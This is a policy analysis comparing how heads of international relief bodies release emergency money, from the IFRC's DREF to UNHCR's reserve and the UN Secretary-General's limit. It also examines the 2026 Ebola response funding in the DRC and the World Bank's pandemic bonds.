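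In 2020 the Relief Coordinator gave up some control over where the money went in order to save time. The US$95 million for COVID-19 went to the headquarters of UN agencies as block grants, and the agencies chose which countries to spend it in, within set parameters. OCHA says that the alternative, a global analysis followed by consultations with country teams, would have delayed the money. The agencies decided for themselves where the need was greatest, much as WHO does with its own fund, but the Relief Coordinator had first agreed to give them the money.

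## What can the heads of other international bodies spend without asking?

Most large relief agencies have a way to spend money in a crisis without a vote, as do the UN Secretary-General and at least one international research project. The amounts range from 75,000 Swiss francs (CHF) for a disaster that has not happened yet to US$50 million for a single refugee programme. Some arrangements authorise the official to spend but provide little or no cash.

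### The Red Cross and Red Crescent fund

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) runs the Disaster Response Emergency Fund (DREF). The federation's members are 191 national societies, not governments, and the fund mostly pays for those societies' own work. In 2025 it allocated CHF 77.4 million to 170 operations by societies in 83 countries (IFRC, 2026), or about CHF 455,000 per operation.

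Under IFRC's *Emergency Response Framework (ERF)* (2026), staff in the country apply for these allocations, and the regional head of disaster and crisis work and the manager of the fund approve them. The Secretary General, who heads the federation's staff, does not sign them. When the IFRC makes an emergency appeal to donors, however, the Secretary General must approve how much to ask for, along with the regional director and two under secretaries general.

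The IFRC grades crises yellow, orange or red, and the fund's payment limit rises with the grade. In 2022 the limit was CHF 500,000 for a small emergency and CHF 1 million for a medium one, according to IFRC's *Disaster Response Emergency Fund 2022 Annual Report*. For red emergencies it was CHF 2 million when the limits were new, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *IFRC launches measures to make emergency fund more agile, efficient, localized*.

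The IFRC revised its procedures in June 2025, but the upper two limits appear unchanged. Myanmar and Afghanistan each received exactly CHF 2 million that year after earthquakes. Cuba received CHF 997,990 after Hurricane Melissa, and Yemen received CHF 999,992 for floods. The most likely explanation for totals this close is that country teams in a bad disaster budget up to the limit, knowing that they could use more.

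Smaller requests do not follow this pattern. When Uganda confirmed an Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026, the Uganda Red Cross received CHF 521,073 for a six-month operation, according to IFRC's *Uganda* (2026). The IFRC had graded the outbreak orange, and the amount was about half the 2022 ceiling for that grade.

Country teams regularly reach the ceiling, but it protects the fund. One red emergency at CHF 2 million takes less than 3% of what the fund allocated in 2025, so the IFRC can respond to many emergencies at once. The ceiling also means that the fund can only start the response in the worst disasters, and donors have to pay for the rest through an appeal.

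The ceiling depends partly on how a crisis is graded. The regional head can approve an orange grade, but a red grade needs the Secretary General and at least three other officials. The Secretary General therefore helps to set the ceiling for the gravest crises without handling the request for money. Since June 2025 the ceiling has also been lower for national societies that are late with their reports on earlier operations.

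The revised procedures also let the IFRC release money in stages. Within 24 hours of a request reaching Geneva, the fund's staff check that the society is eligible and has no serious compliance problems. They can then release 25% of the money while the full review continues. A grant of CHF 149,859 for South Sudan was at this stage when the 2025 accounts closed, so the accounts include only the first 25%, about CHF 37,500.

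For a disaster that is about to happen, a national society can get up to CHF 75,000 and has 45 days to spend it. The first societies to use this option, including those of Iraq and Jamaica, received CHF 80,000, so the cap probably excludes some IFRC costs. The application form contains the funding agreement, so the IFRC can transfer the money as soon as it approves the request, whereas the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund cannot pay a grant until both sides have exchanged letters. Because the sum is small, the IFRC loses little if the disaster never happens.

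A society can also agree a detailed plan with the IFRC well before a drought or flood, with up to CHF 950,000 in funding. The society can carry out the plan twice before submitting a revised version.

The fund relies on voluntary contributions, backed by an insurance policy. In 2025 it could draw on CHF 82.7 million, including CHF 15 million of insurance cover, against a target of CHF 100 million. The policy paid out for the first time in 2024, after Typhoon Yagi in Asia. The payout was CHF 14.4 million, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre.

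The fund used to lend emergency appeals the money to start, and an appeal had to repay its loan once it had raised twice that amount. Many appeals raised too little, and repayment was so low that IFRC called the loans "increasingly unsustainable". Since June 2025, only red appeals have received loans, and the rest have received grants. This saves country teams from budgeting for repayments they will probably never make, but the fund now gets nothing back from medium-sized appeals that do well.

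### The World Food Programme and UNICEF

The Executive Director, who heads the World Food Programme (WFP), can release money from its Immediate Response Account without a vote of the Executive Board, the committee of member states that governs the agency. The account has existed since 1991. Donors give it flexible money, which WFP lends to operations whose own donations have not yet arrived. Repayments go back into the account.

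Approving an emergency operation is a separate power with its own limit. Under the authority the Board delegated in 2020, the Executive Director could approve a new emergency operation alone if it cost up to US$50 million. Larger operations also needed the agreement of the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, one of WFP's two parent bodies. Even a very large operation could therefore begin before member states had voted on it.

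The limit applies to the operation's whole budget, not to the loan from the account. For example, if the Executive Director approves a US$40 million operation after a cyclone, it might start with only US$10 million in cash, which WFP lends it from the account to buy the first shipments of food. WFP would then raise the other US$30 million from donors.

UNICEF's Emergency Programme Fund also makes loans, but only to UNICEF's own offices. The Executive Director controls the fund, and the emergency office at headquarters handles requests. UNICEF's Executive Board sets the fund's size, which for many years was US$75 million per two-year budget period. The money comes from UNICEF's unearmarked income. Country offices repay it from donations to their appeals, and UNICEF can then lend it again.

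UNICEF gets a good deal of unearmarked income, partly from private donors. WHO gets much less, so it has to ask donors to contribute specifically to its contingency fund. If a UNICEF appeal fails, UNICEF covers the loss with money that would otherwise have paid for ordinary work with children elsewhere.

### The High Commissioner for Refugees

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, sets aside part of its budget each year as an Operational Reserve. Its *Financial Rules for Voluntary Funds Administered by the High Commissioner for Refugees* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, set the reserve at 5% of the agency's planned activities. If those came to US$8 billion, the reserve would be US$400 million.

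The High Commissioner, who heads the agency, can move money from the reserve to other parts of the budget, but no programme may receive more than US$50 million from it in a calendar year. In this example, eight programmes at the maximum would use up the reserve. The rules do not define "programme". If each country's operation counts separately, the High Commissioner could move up to US$250 million in response to a war that drives refugees into five neighbouring countries.

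The reserve has broader uses than the other funds. It can pay to help refugees or displaced people whom the approved budget did not cover, but it can also add money to existing work or cover unexpected cost increases. A High Commissioner could therefore spend part of it on higher fuel prices, leaving less for people displaced by the next war.

The Executive Committee, the body of member states that approves UNHCR's budget, approves the reserve as part of that budget. This gives the High Commissioner permission to spend, but almost all the cash still has to come from donors. UNHCR can sign contracts only against money it holds, pledges from governments, and half the value of firm pledges from other reputable organisations. A working capital fund can cover gaps while it waits for contributions.

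Suppose refugees cross a border in large numbers and the High Commissioner moves US$50 million from the reserve to the country where they arrive. UNHCR has US$20 million in cash that it can use there. A government pledges US$12 million, and a foundation pledges US$6 million, half of which counts toward what UNHCR can commit. UNHCR can then sign contracts worth US$35 million. The other US$15 million has to wait for more donations, unless the working capital fund can advance it.

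If the reserve cannot fully meet a new need, the High Commissioner can approve a supplementary budget and appeal to donors to pay for it. The rules set no ceiling on these budgets, and member states only "take note" of them afterwards. The rules also let the High Commissioner make exceptions to them, as long as the exceptions are consistent with the UN's financial regulations. The US$50 million limit therefore constrains spending less than donors' ability to decline to give.

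The High Commissioner does not have to do any of this personally, because the rules define "High Commissioner" to include any staff member to whom he or she has delegated the matter.

### The UN Secretary-General

The UN Secretary-General can commit the UN to spending on threats to peace and security, but he has no pool of money set aside for it. Under the UN's financial regulations, he must wait for the General Assembly to approve funding for any expense outside the approved budget, unless he certifies that the expense falls under the Assembly's resolution on "unforeseen and extraordinary expenses".

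The resolution for 2026 presumably keeps the 2025 draft's US$8 million limit on what the UN Secretary-General can commit in a year on his own authority. Suppose he sends ceasefire observers to a border in February at a cost of US$5 million. He certifies the expense and signs the contracts. In June, a second team would cost US$4 million and bring the year's total to US$9 million, so he needs the agreement of the budget advisory committee. In September, the Security Council decides on an operation that will need commitments of US$12 million. Because this is above US$10 million, the matter must go to the General Assembly.

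If member states have not yet paid their dues, the UN can pay for these contracts from its Working Capital Fund, which it must repay as soon as contributions arrive. The fund also covers shortfalls from late dues in the rest of the regular budget, including salaries, so if many governments pay late, ordinary spending can use it up before a crisis begins.

The UN Secretary-General's limit of eight million dollars is low compared with that of the High Commissioner for Refugees, who can move more than six times as much to one programme. The difference probably comes from who pays. Donors to UNHCR give voluntarily and can stop, whereas every member state must pay its share of what the Secretary-General commits, even if it opposed the mission. Governments therefore have a reason to keep the Secretary-General's limit low and to insist on a vote for larger amounts.

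### ITER's reserve fund

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Its reserve fund is for problems that emerge over months rather than for disaster relief, but it is a useful comparison because it is the only research project in this group.

ITER's members supply most of its parts directly and pay for them from their own budgets, through national bodies called Domestic Agencies. The central organisation, under the Director-General, is responsible for making the parts fit together. This division made design changes very hard to agree on. Suppose engineers in France had to move a cooling pipe, and the change added €4 million to the cost of a part that South Korea had promised to deliver. South Korea had little reason to pay for a change that helped the whole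 project, and the Director-General had no money to offer. The two sides could argue for months while other work waited.

Bernard Bigot became Director-General of ITER in March 2015, when the project was years late. He asked the members for a reserve fund as part of a plan to speed up decisions, and the ITER Council, which represents all the members, accepted the plan. The fund was to pay for extra work caused by design changes, so that a Domestic Agency would no longer lose money by agreeing to one. The plan also gave the Director-General more authority over technical decisions and created an Executive Project Board, where he met the heads of the Domestic Agencies.

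Bigot had less discretion than the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator has. He managed the fund, but the Domestic Agencies had a say through the board, and some of them stood to receive the money. They agreed in advance to pay for a class of problems, so they did not have to negotiate over who would pay each time one came up. That seems sensible for a project in which delay is expensive but nobody needs an answer the same day, though it would be slow in an emergency.

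### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who releases the money | Main ceiling | Where the cash comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO Contingency Fund for Emergencies | Executive Director for emergencies; an Assistant Director-General or delegate up to US$500,000 | None for one emergency | Voluntary contributions and repaid loans |
| UN Central Emergency Response Fund | Emergency Relief Coordinator | Normally US$30 million per crisis for rapid-response grants | Voluntary contributions; repaid loans for the small loan element |
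| Red Cross and Red Crescent DREF | Regional head of disaster and crisis work, with the fund's manager | CHF 1 million for orange and CHF 2 million for red emergencies (2022 limits) | Voluntary contributions, insurance and some repaid loans |
| WFP Immediate Response Account | Executive Director | US$50 million for approving an operation alone (2020 delegation) | Flexible voluntary contributions and repaid loans |
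| UNICEF Emergency Programme Fund | Executive Director, through the emergency office | Size of the fund, long US$75 million for two years | Unearmarked income and repaid loans |
| UNHCR Operational Reserve | High Commissioner or a delegate | US$50 million per programme per year | Mostly voluntary contributions, which may not have arrived |
| UN "unforeseen and extraordinary expenses" | Secretary-General | US$8 million a year for peace and security, more with the budget committee's concurrence | Dues, with advances from the Working Capital Fund |
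| ITER reserve fund | Director-General, with the Domestic Agencies involved | What the members put in | Contributions from the members |

The head of the organisation often does not decide on individual releases, even where the rules name him or her as the decision-maker. Emergency managers make these decisions at WHO and the IFRC, and UNHCR allows the same. In a fund that makes a hundred or more payments a year, the head's more important decisions are who can approve payments and how to grade the worst crises.

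Most of the ceilings limit spending on a single emergency or programme, not an official's total spending. The exception is the Secretary-General's limit, which covers the whole year. Under the others, an official who faces enough separate crises can empty the fund without breaking a rule. That may be acceptable for relief agencies, whose crises arise in different places and rarely have anything to do with the official who pays for them. These ceilings would be a weaker safeguard if the official could influence what counted as a new emergency.

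Several bodies require a second approval above a set amount, but the approver is usually someone who can answer quickly. At WHO the approver is a more senior manager, and at WFP it was the head of another agency. The Secretary-General asks a committee of experts before he has to ask the member states. In the other arrangements in the table, no single release is large enough to need a vote.

Both the IFRC and the UN fund have found it hard to keep lending to borrowers that depend on an appeal for repayment. If donors ignore the crisis, the borrower cannot repay, and the loan in effect becomes a grant.

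## Does the money arrive sooner, and does that change the outcome?

The Ebola epidemic that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2026 is a good test of whether contingency funds save time. Three funds announced money within two weeks of the government declaring the outbreak. The epidemic still became the second largest on record, and by 30 November it had killed more than 6,000 people, according to RTTNews' *Ebola Death Toll In DR Congo Crosses 6,000* (2026). The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment.

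### The first two weeks

WHO learned of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and waited for laboratory confirmation before announcing it on 15 May, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026). By then there were 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths.

WHO released US$500,000 from its contingency fund the same day, and another US$3.4 million for the DRC and Uganda on 19 May. In 2014, WHO's first Ebola appeals raised US$7 million, which it could not use for 70 days. This time the fund made the first money available sooner, as WHO released more than half that amount within four days of the announcement without first appealing to donors.

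Outsiders can't easily check whether WHO meets its 24-hour target, because its public list of releases gives neither the date of each request nor the date the money reached the people spending it.

The target also does not cover the time before the first request. The list has no entry for this outbreak between 5 and 15 May, although WHO's rules allow up to US$50,000 for an event it has not yet graded. WHO had used that option on 2 May for an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde. It may have paid for the early work in the DRC from its regional fund for Africa or its ordinary budget.

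On 17 May, WHO declared the outbreak a public health emergency of international concern. On 22 May, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, Tom Fletcher, announced up to US$60 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund for the DRC and the wider region (Guldogan, 2026). That is twice the fund's normal ceiling for one crisis. A week later, the Pandemic Fund announced up to US$220.6 million.

### How the Pandemic Fund releases emergency money

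The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, gives grants to help low- and middle-income countries prepare for pandemics. Its governing board makes most emergency decisions itself, unlike the boards and assemblies that oversee the WHO and UN funds.

The Pandemic Fund had no emergency procedure when mpox spread in Africa in 2024. It provided US$128.9 million quickly because it happened to be considering a round of proposals and several of the worst-hit countries had applied, according to Devex's *The Pandemic Fund considers an emergency financing model*. The board adopted an emergency procedure in June 2025 so that the fund would not have to depend on luck again.

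Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), a WHO declaration of an international emergency starts the process but releases no money. The fund's staff must write a note for the board within five days and arrange an online meeting within three weeks. The board then decides by consensus whether to activate the procedure.

Countries that already have projects with the fund can then ask to redirect unspent money. Staff meet them within a week, and the countries have two more weeks to send a request with signed letters of support from their partners. Staff take two days to classify the change as minor or major, and technical experts take three days to review it. The fund's Executive Head has two days to decide on a minor change. A major change goes to the board, which approves it if no member objects within a week.

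The Executive Head can approve only minor changes, such as moving less than 20% of a project's budget between its components. For a US$10 million project, the Executive Head could approve a transfer of US$1.5 million, but the board would have to approve one of US$2.5 million. Adding an activity to deal with the emergency counts as a major change, apparently whatever it costs. A country that wanted to add Ebola testing to a laboratory project, surely a common request in an Ebola outbreak, would need the board's approval.

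The procedure allows up to eight weeks between WHO's declaration and a decision on a major change. In 2026 the board took 12 days to activate the procedure, within the three-week limit. If every later step had taken the full time allowed, the board would have decided the last major requests around 3 July.

Little of the money was new. According to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026), up to US$175.7 million, about 80% of the total, was to come from projects already under way in the DRC and other countries in the region. The remaining US$44.9 million depended on approving projects faster in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo. The World Bank's *Ebola Response* (2026) describes a similar mix of existing and new financing, worth US$243 million, and an option for countries to repurpose project money without new approvals.

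Redirecting money saves time because someone has already approved it and countries have the staff and bank accounts to use it. But the Pandemic Fund mostly pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, so heavy use of this option could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak.

### What happened to the UN's US$60 million

The Relief Coordinator allocated the UN money in parts. On 18 June he released US$4 million for Uganda, which Xinhua's *UN allocates 4 mln USD to support Uganda's Ebola response* (2026) described as part of the US$60 million. Burundi and South Sudan received US$8 million to prepare for possible cases, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN releases $8 million for Ebola readiness in South Sudan, Burundi*.

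On 14 August, 12 weeks after the first announcement, Fletcher said "Ebola is winning" and allocated US$30.5 million on top of an earlier US$24 million, according to allAfrica's *'Ebola Is Winning'* (2026). Until then, he had allocated only 40% of the amount he announced in May. If the US$24 million included the grants to Uganda, Burundi and South Sudan, the DRC had received at most US$12 million, even though it had almost all the cases.

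A week later, the Central African Republic received US$3 million (Güldoğan, 2026). That brought the total to US$57.5 million, so the "additional" money in August may have been the rest of the original US$60 million.

The Relief Coordinator may have been waiting for good proposals, or holding money back in case the virus spread to more countries. Agencies with reserves could start work as soon as he announced the maximum, but the fund's grants can be backdated by only six weeks. An agency that started on 22 May could recover its first costs only if its grant arrived by 3 July.

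### Pledged, disbursed and traced

WHO and the UN fund had together announced about US$64 million. The first regional response plan, which WHO wrote with Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, needed US$518 million up to the end of November, so most of the response depended on other donors.

Pledges grew much faster than payments. The June figures below come from Africa CDC, as reported in The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). The August figures come from *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), a statement by The Independent Panel, a group of senior figures who review how the world handles pandemics. The November figures combine a funding estimate from Yeni Şafak's *Africa CDC warns two-thirds of pledged Ebola funds remain undisbursed* with case counts from Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola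 outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning amid rising infections* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Pledged | Released or disbursed | Confirmed cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | US$910 million | Under US$90 million | 875 | 202 |
| 22–23 August | US$1.3 billion | US$333.3 million | Over 5,500 | Over 2,640 |
| Early November | US$2.9 billion, including goods | About a third | 11,114 | 5,433 |

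These totals are rough. In August, Africa CDC said that donors had released US$758 million, more than twice the amount on the tracker it runs with WHO. The Independent Panel could not explain the difference. The United States had announced more than US$512 million that did not appear on the tracker.

The money also wasn't divided according to the plan. By 23 August, the tracker showed US$80.2 million disbursed for research and the development of vaccines, treatments and tests, more than the US$67.7 million budgeted. Patient care had received US$753,200 of the US$66.5 million it needed, or about 1%. Some of the untracked American money may have paid for care. Even so, the Independent Panel named earmarking as part of the problem and asked donors to attach as few conditions as possible.

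Disbursed money usually goes to implementing partners, which then have to pass it on or spend it. In October, donors said they had disbursed US$962 million to these partners, according to Africanews' *Africa CDC probes missing millions meant for ebola response* (2026). Africa CDC and the Congolese health authorities could trace only a little over US$200 million to the organisations carrying out the response. Fewer than 30% of the partners turned up to account for their money, so much of the gap may be unreported spending.

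The Independent Panel noted in August that health workers were still waiting for pay. In mid-November the UN and its partners said that late payments were causing tension and slowing the response, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). In guidance for this outbreak, WHO (2026) urged governments to approve spending faster and transfer money promptly to local authorities. A contingency fund can speed up the first release of money, but health workers in Bunia are paid only when the last transfer arrives.

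### What reviewers blame

The response to the Ebola outbreak in Congo started late because nobody recognised the outbreak. Genetic sequencing suggests the virus had been circulating since mid-February, three months before WHO released any money. Congolese officials said that a local laboratory's tests were set up for the wrong strain and that samples sent to Kinshasa were badly stored or shipped, according to Reuters' *Flawed tests and funerals allowed Ebola to spread undetected in Congo*. Funerals also spread the virus before anyone raised the alarm.

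Some researchers also blame aid cuts. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026), from the Barcelona Institute for Global Health, reports that funding for the DRC from USAID, the US development agency, fell from about US$1.2 billion in fiscal year 2024 to US$715 million in 2025. It argues that the steepest cuts overlapped with the months of undetected spread. But the 2025 fiscal year ended in September, more than four months before the virus is thought to have started spreading, so the cuts came first. They could still have weakened surveillance. The paper acknowledges that timing alone doesn't prove cause, and the US State Department disputes the claim.

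Once the response began, violence and mistrust held it back. By 12 November, WHO had verified 81 attacks on health care. One attack in North Kivu a week earlier killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and disrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 contacts of patients. According to Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, more than 80% of new cases were people not on any contact list. He called coordination between the DRC and donors "a collective failure" in remarks reported in The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026).

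By mid-November, health teams had brought most of the early centres of the epidemic under control, and new cases in Bunia had halved. But cases in North Kivu were rising, and the DRC was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week. WHO and Africa CDC now say they need US$1.576 billion for the six months from November, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). That is three times the cost of their first plan.

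A faster release in May would have done little about the faulty tests or the armed groups. Faster money might have helped with late pay and staff shortages, but those problems arose mostly after the first releases, when the response depended on donors and the organisations passing along the donors' money.

### Outbreaks with and without the fund

Other Ebola outbreaks make it hard to attribute success or failure to WHO's fund, which has existed only since 2015. The table's data on the three oldest outbreaks come from del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues, and its figure for deaths in Kasai comes from Infostart's *Ritka ebola-variáns okozta járvány miatt aggódnak az orvosok* (2026).

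| Outbreak | WHO fund in place at the start? | Vaccine | Deaths | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isiro, DRC, 2012 | No | None | 34 | About three months |
| West Africa, 2014–16 | No | None licensed | Over 11,300 | About two years |
| Kivu and Ituri, DRC, 2018–20 | Yes | Experimental, given to over 300,000 people | Over 2,280 | Nearly two years |
| Kasai, DRC, 2025 | Yes | Licensed | 45 | About three months |
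| Eastern DRC, 2026 | Yes | None approved | Over 6,000 by 30 November | Continuing |

Countries have contained Ebola quickly both with the fund and without it, and have suffered long epidemics in both situations too.

The 2025 Kasai outbreak is the closest match for the funding of the 2026 outbreak. WHO started with US$500,000 in both, and within five days it had released a total of US$2 million for Kasai and US$3.9 million in 2026. The 2026 outbreak was no easier to contain despite the larger sum, which suggests that early money did not decide the outcome. WHO said that the US$2 million helped to stop the Kasai outbreak, which is plausible, but health workers there also had a licensed vaccine.

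The comparison with Isiro is different because both outbreaks involved the same virus. In 2012 a field laboratory from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reached the area within days, and nobody needed to launch an emergency appeal. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues call the comparison with 2026 as close to a controlled experiment as epidemics tend to offer. That seems too strong, because the 2026 outbreak spread through an area with armed conflict, displaced people and mobile mining workers, any of which could have made it harder to contain. Still, Isiro shows that a permanent surveillance system can do much of what a contingency fund is meant to do, and do it earlier.

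Uganda and the DRC had the same virus in the same month, and both received money from the same US$3.4 million release. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, and its outbreak ended in July, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Uganda confirmed an imported case in the same week that the DRC confirmed its outbreak, so it had a few cases when the DRC already had hundreds. Early money probably achieves more when health workers find the disease early and can move around safely.

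### What this evidence can show

Evaluators can fairly easily tell whether a fund saves time by counting the days between request, release and payment, and comparing them with the wait for donors in earlier crises such as the one in 2014. It is much harder to tell whether the fund saves lives, because nobody can observe the same outbreak without it.

Comparing emergencies that received money with those that didn't could mislead. Officials release more for worse crises, so larger releases will tend to precede worse outcomes even if the money helps. Successes are also hard to see, because an outbreak that ends after a few dozen cases gets little attention, and nobody knows how large it would have become. Evaluators might learn more by tracing what the first money paid for, such as a laboratory team, and checking when that team arrived and whether it would have come without the money.

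The speed at which Ebola spreads gives a rough idea of how much earlier funding could matter. In the 2026 outbreak in Congo, confirmed cases rose from 875 on 18 June to 2,423 on 21 July (the later count is from Dönmez, 2026, *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Congo tops 2,400 cases, nearly 1,000 deaths*). They doubled about every 22 days, though wider testing may explain part of the rise. At that rate, an outbreak grows almost ninefold in 70 days, the length of the funding delay in 2014. Removing such a delay could help a great deal if lack of money is holding up the response. In 2026, however, the virus had probably spread undetected for about three months, longer than the delay WHO's fund was built to remove.

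### Can the money arrive too quickly?

An article in the global affairs magazine Diplomatic Courier (2011) warned that too much emphasis on speed could lead the UN fund to finance the wrong things. It cited an Oxfam evaluation of the 2006 aid response in Lebanon, which found that pressure to spend early could make agencies rush to be seen doing something and overlook what people needed. A study of aid in Sri Lanka found hasty decisions and unsuitable projects. Another study, based on the views of people who receive aid, found that the focus on speed kept agencies from listening to them.

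These studies looked at aid agencies in general, not at the UN fund. Some of the pressure to look busy after a disaster comes from donors and the public, and a fund that already has its money may face less of it. But the UN fund's six-month deadline for spending grants adds a new pressure.

The 2026 response gives the argument some support. In August, response teams were meeting resistance from communities "almost on a daily basis", according to a WHO official quoted in *Ebola outbreak in Congo becomes deadliest ever recorded* (Tastan Sevinc, 2026). WHO, Africa CDC and the Congolese government were only then shifting to a community-led approach, three months after the outbreak was announced. Slower spending in May might have left more time to win people's trust, although distrust of the authorities had already hampered the 2018–20 response in the same provinces.

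Waiting is also harmful, because an outbreak growing at the rate of June and July becomes about a quarter larger every week. Spending US$500,000 badly is a small loss by comparison, so it makes sense to release a modest amount immediately and take more care over larger grants, especially for work that depends on local cooperation.

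## Should the agency head's judgement or a fixed trigger release the money?

Most of the funds described so far rely on an official's judgement. The alternative is a trigger, a condition that donors or member states fix in advance, such as a river level or a number of deaths. The fund pays out as soon as the condition is met, and not before.

Judgement works well in unexpected crises because no one has to foresee them and write a rule for them. For example, CERF (2025) reported in a review of the UN fund's first twenty years that it allocated US$20.5 million within hours of the outbreak of full-scale war in Ukraine in 2022, and another US$40 million some weeks later.

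Officials can also wait too long. During the strong El Niño of 2015–16, a shift in Pacific weather that brings drought to some regions and floods to others, the fund allocated over US$119 million to 19 countries. An independent review found that most country teams applied only when people were already suffering its effects. Relying on judgement also exposes officials to pressure. A large donor may want money for an ally, and a government may not want the UN to call its drought an emergency. Favouritism is hard to prove in any one case, because an official can nearly always find a humanitarian reason for a release.

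A fixed trigger takes that pressure off the official, but it can fail to release money in a real emergency or release it when there is none. Insurers call both problems basis risk. The World Bank ran the best-known experiment with a trigger from 2017 to 2020.

### How the pandemic bonds worked

After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, wanted money that would reach poor countries before an outbreak got out of control. The Bank announced the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in May 2016. It had a "cash window" of donated money, which a steering body of donor governments released by vote, and a larger "insurance window", which paid out only when a trigger was met.

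The insurance came from catastrophe bonds and swaps, which the World Bank (2017) priced on 28 June 2017. An investor who buys a catastrophe bond lends money at a high interest rate and gets it back after a few years, but loses some or all of it if a disaster of a defined kind happens first. The swaps were contracts under which reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, promised to pay in the same circumstances.

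| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New influenza viruses, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Bonds | US$225 million | US$95 million |
| Swaps | US$50 million | US$55 million |
| Interest on the bonds | 6.5% above LIBOR, then a benchmark bank lending rate | 11.1% above LIBOR |
| Modelled chance of a payout in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
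| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

The modelled chances come from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a running record of the bonds kept by the trade publication Artemis. An investor who put US$1 million into Class B earned at least US$111,000 a year and could lose the whole million. Donor governments paid the premiums, and the World Bank's poorest members would receive any payout as grants.

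The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out only if an outbreak met set conditions, which AIR Worldwide, a modelling firm, checked against WHO's published figures. The conditions differed by disease and took up much of a 386-page prospectus, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). A payout for influenza required 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days, while one for Ebola required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries and a growth rate that satisfied a formula.

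### Nothing for Ebola

The Ebola outbreak of 2018–20 in the eastern DRC was the first serious test. Class B would pay in steps as deaths rose. At 250 deaths it would pay 30%, or US$45 million including the swaps. The outbreak passed that number by December 2018. By June 2019 almost 1,400 people had died, enough for 60%, or US$90 million.

The insurance window paid nothing. A few people died of Ebola in neighbouring Uganda, but not the 20 required. In *The devil's in the detail*, a review of unconventional ways to finance pandemic response, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to this requirement and note that Uganda may have undercounted its deaths. Investors had asked whether a body carried across the border would count.

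The border condition probably made sense to people thinking of 2014, when Ebola moved between three fairly small countries. It is a poor measure of how bad an outbreak is in a country the size of the DRC. Perversely, the better health workers did at keeping Ebola out of Uganda, the less likely the payout became.

The cash window did pay grants of US$11.4 million for a smaller Ebola outbreak in 2018 and US$50 million for the large one in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). In February 2019 the steering body approved up to US$20 million within three days of the Congolese government's request, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service. The second half followed in May, within three days of another vote (World Bank, *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) Released an Additional $10 Million*, 2019).

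For the same outbreak, the donors' vote released US$50 million, while the trigger released nothing. But the vote came about two months after the death toll had passed 250. A trigger without the border condition might well have released nearly as much in a single payment, and sooner.

### US$196 million for COVID-19

The coronavirus conditions were similar, with a 12-week waiting period counted from 31 December 2019, the day China informed WHO of the outbreak.

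| Condition | When COVID-19 met it |
|---|---|
| At least 250 cases | Long before late February, when China had over 78,000 |
| At least 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the World Bank | Long before late February, when China had over 2,700 |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Around 27 February, when Iran reported its 26th death |
| 12 weeks since the start | 24 March |
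| Exponential growth in countries that can borrow from the World Bank | The week beginning 31 March |

Confirmed cases also had to make up more than 20% of all reported cases.

The growth condition was the last to hold up the money. In its first calculation, around 9 April, AIR found that growth was not positive. Artemis thought China could be the reason, because it counts as a World Bank borrower and its falling case numbers pulled down the total. If so, this delayed a payment to countries where the virus was only starting to spread. In its second report, dated 16 April, AIR found that the outbreak met every condition. By then, 107 days after the outbreak's official start, COVID-19 had killed almost 150,000 people.

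Class B paid in full and Class A paid its 16.67%, for a total of US$195.84 million. The reinsurers' share reached the facility on 24 April and the bondholders' share on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* page. The steering body still had to divide the money, and on 27 April it chose 64 countries to receive between US$1 million and US$15 million each. The last transfers took until the end of September.

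Officials using their judgement released money much earlier. WHO made its first large release in January, and CERF put US$15 million into containment before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

The World Bank argues that the payout came early for the countries it was meant for. When the conditions were complete, the poorest members had reported 4,653 cases, only 0.62% of the world total. This is a fair point, but a low count in countries with few tests is weak evidence that the virus was rare. Meenan, a risk finance specialist at the Centre for Disaster Protection, points out in *The future of pandemic financing* that those cases came from 59 countries, so the signs of a serious crisis were clear well before then. He adds that if the WHO figures had followed a slightly different path, the bonds might easily not have paid.

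### Were the bonds a bad deal?

As a group, investors earned US$96 million in interest and lost US$132.5 million. Class A holders probably made a small profit, since they lost a sixth of their money but earned a margin above LIBOR that came to about 18% over nearly three years. Class B holders lost their whole investment, and interest made up for perhaps a third of it.

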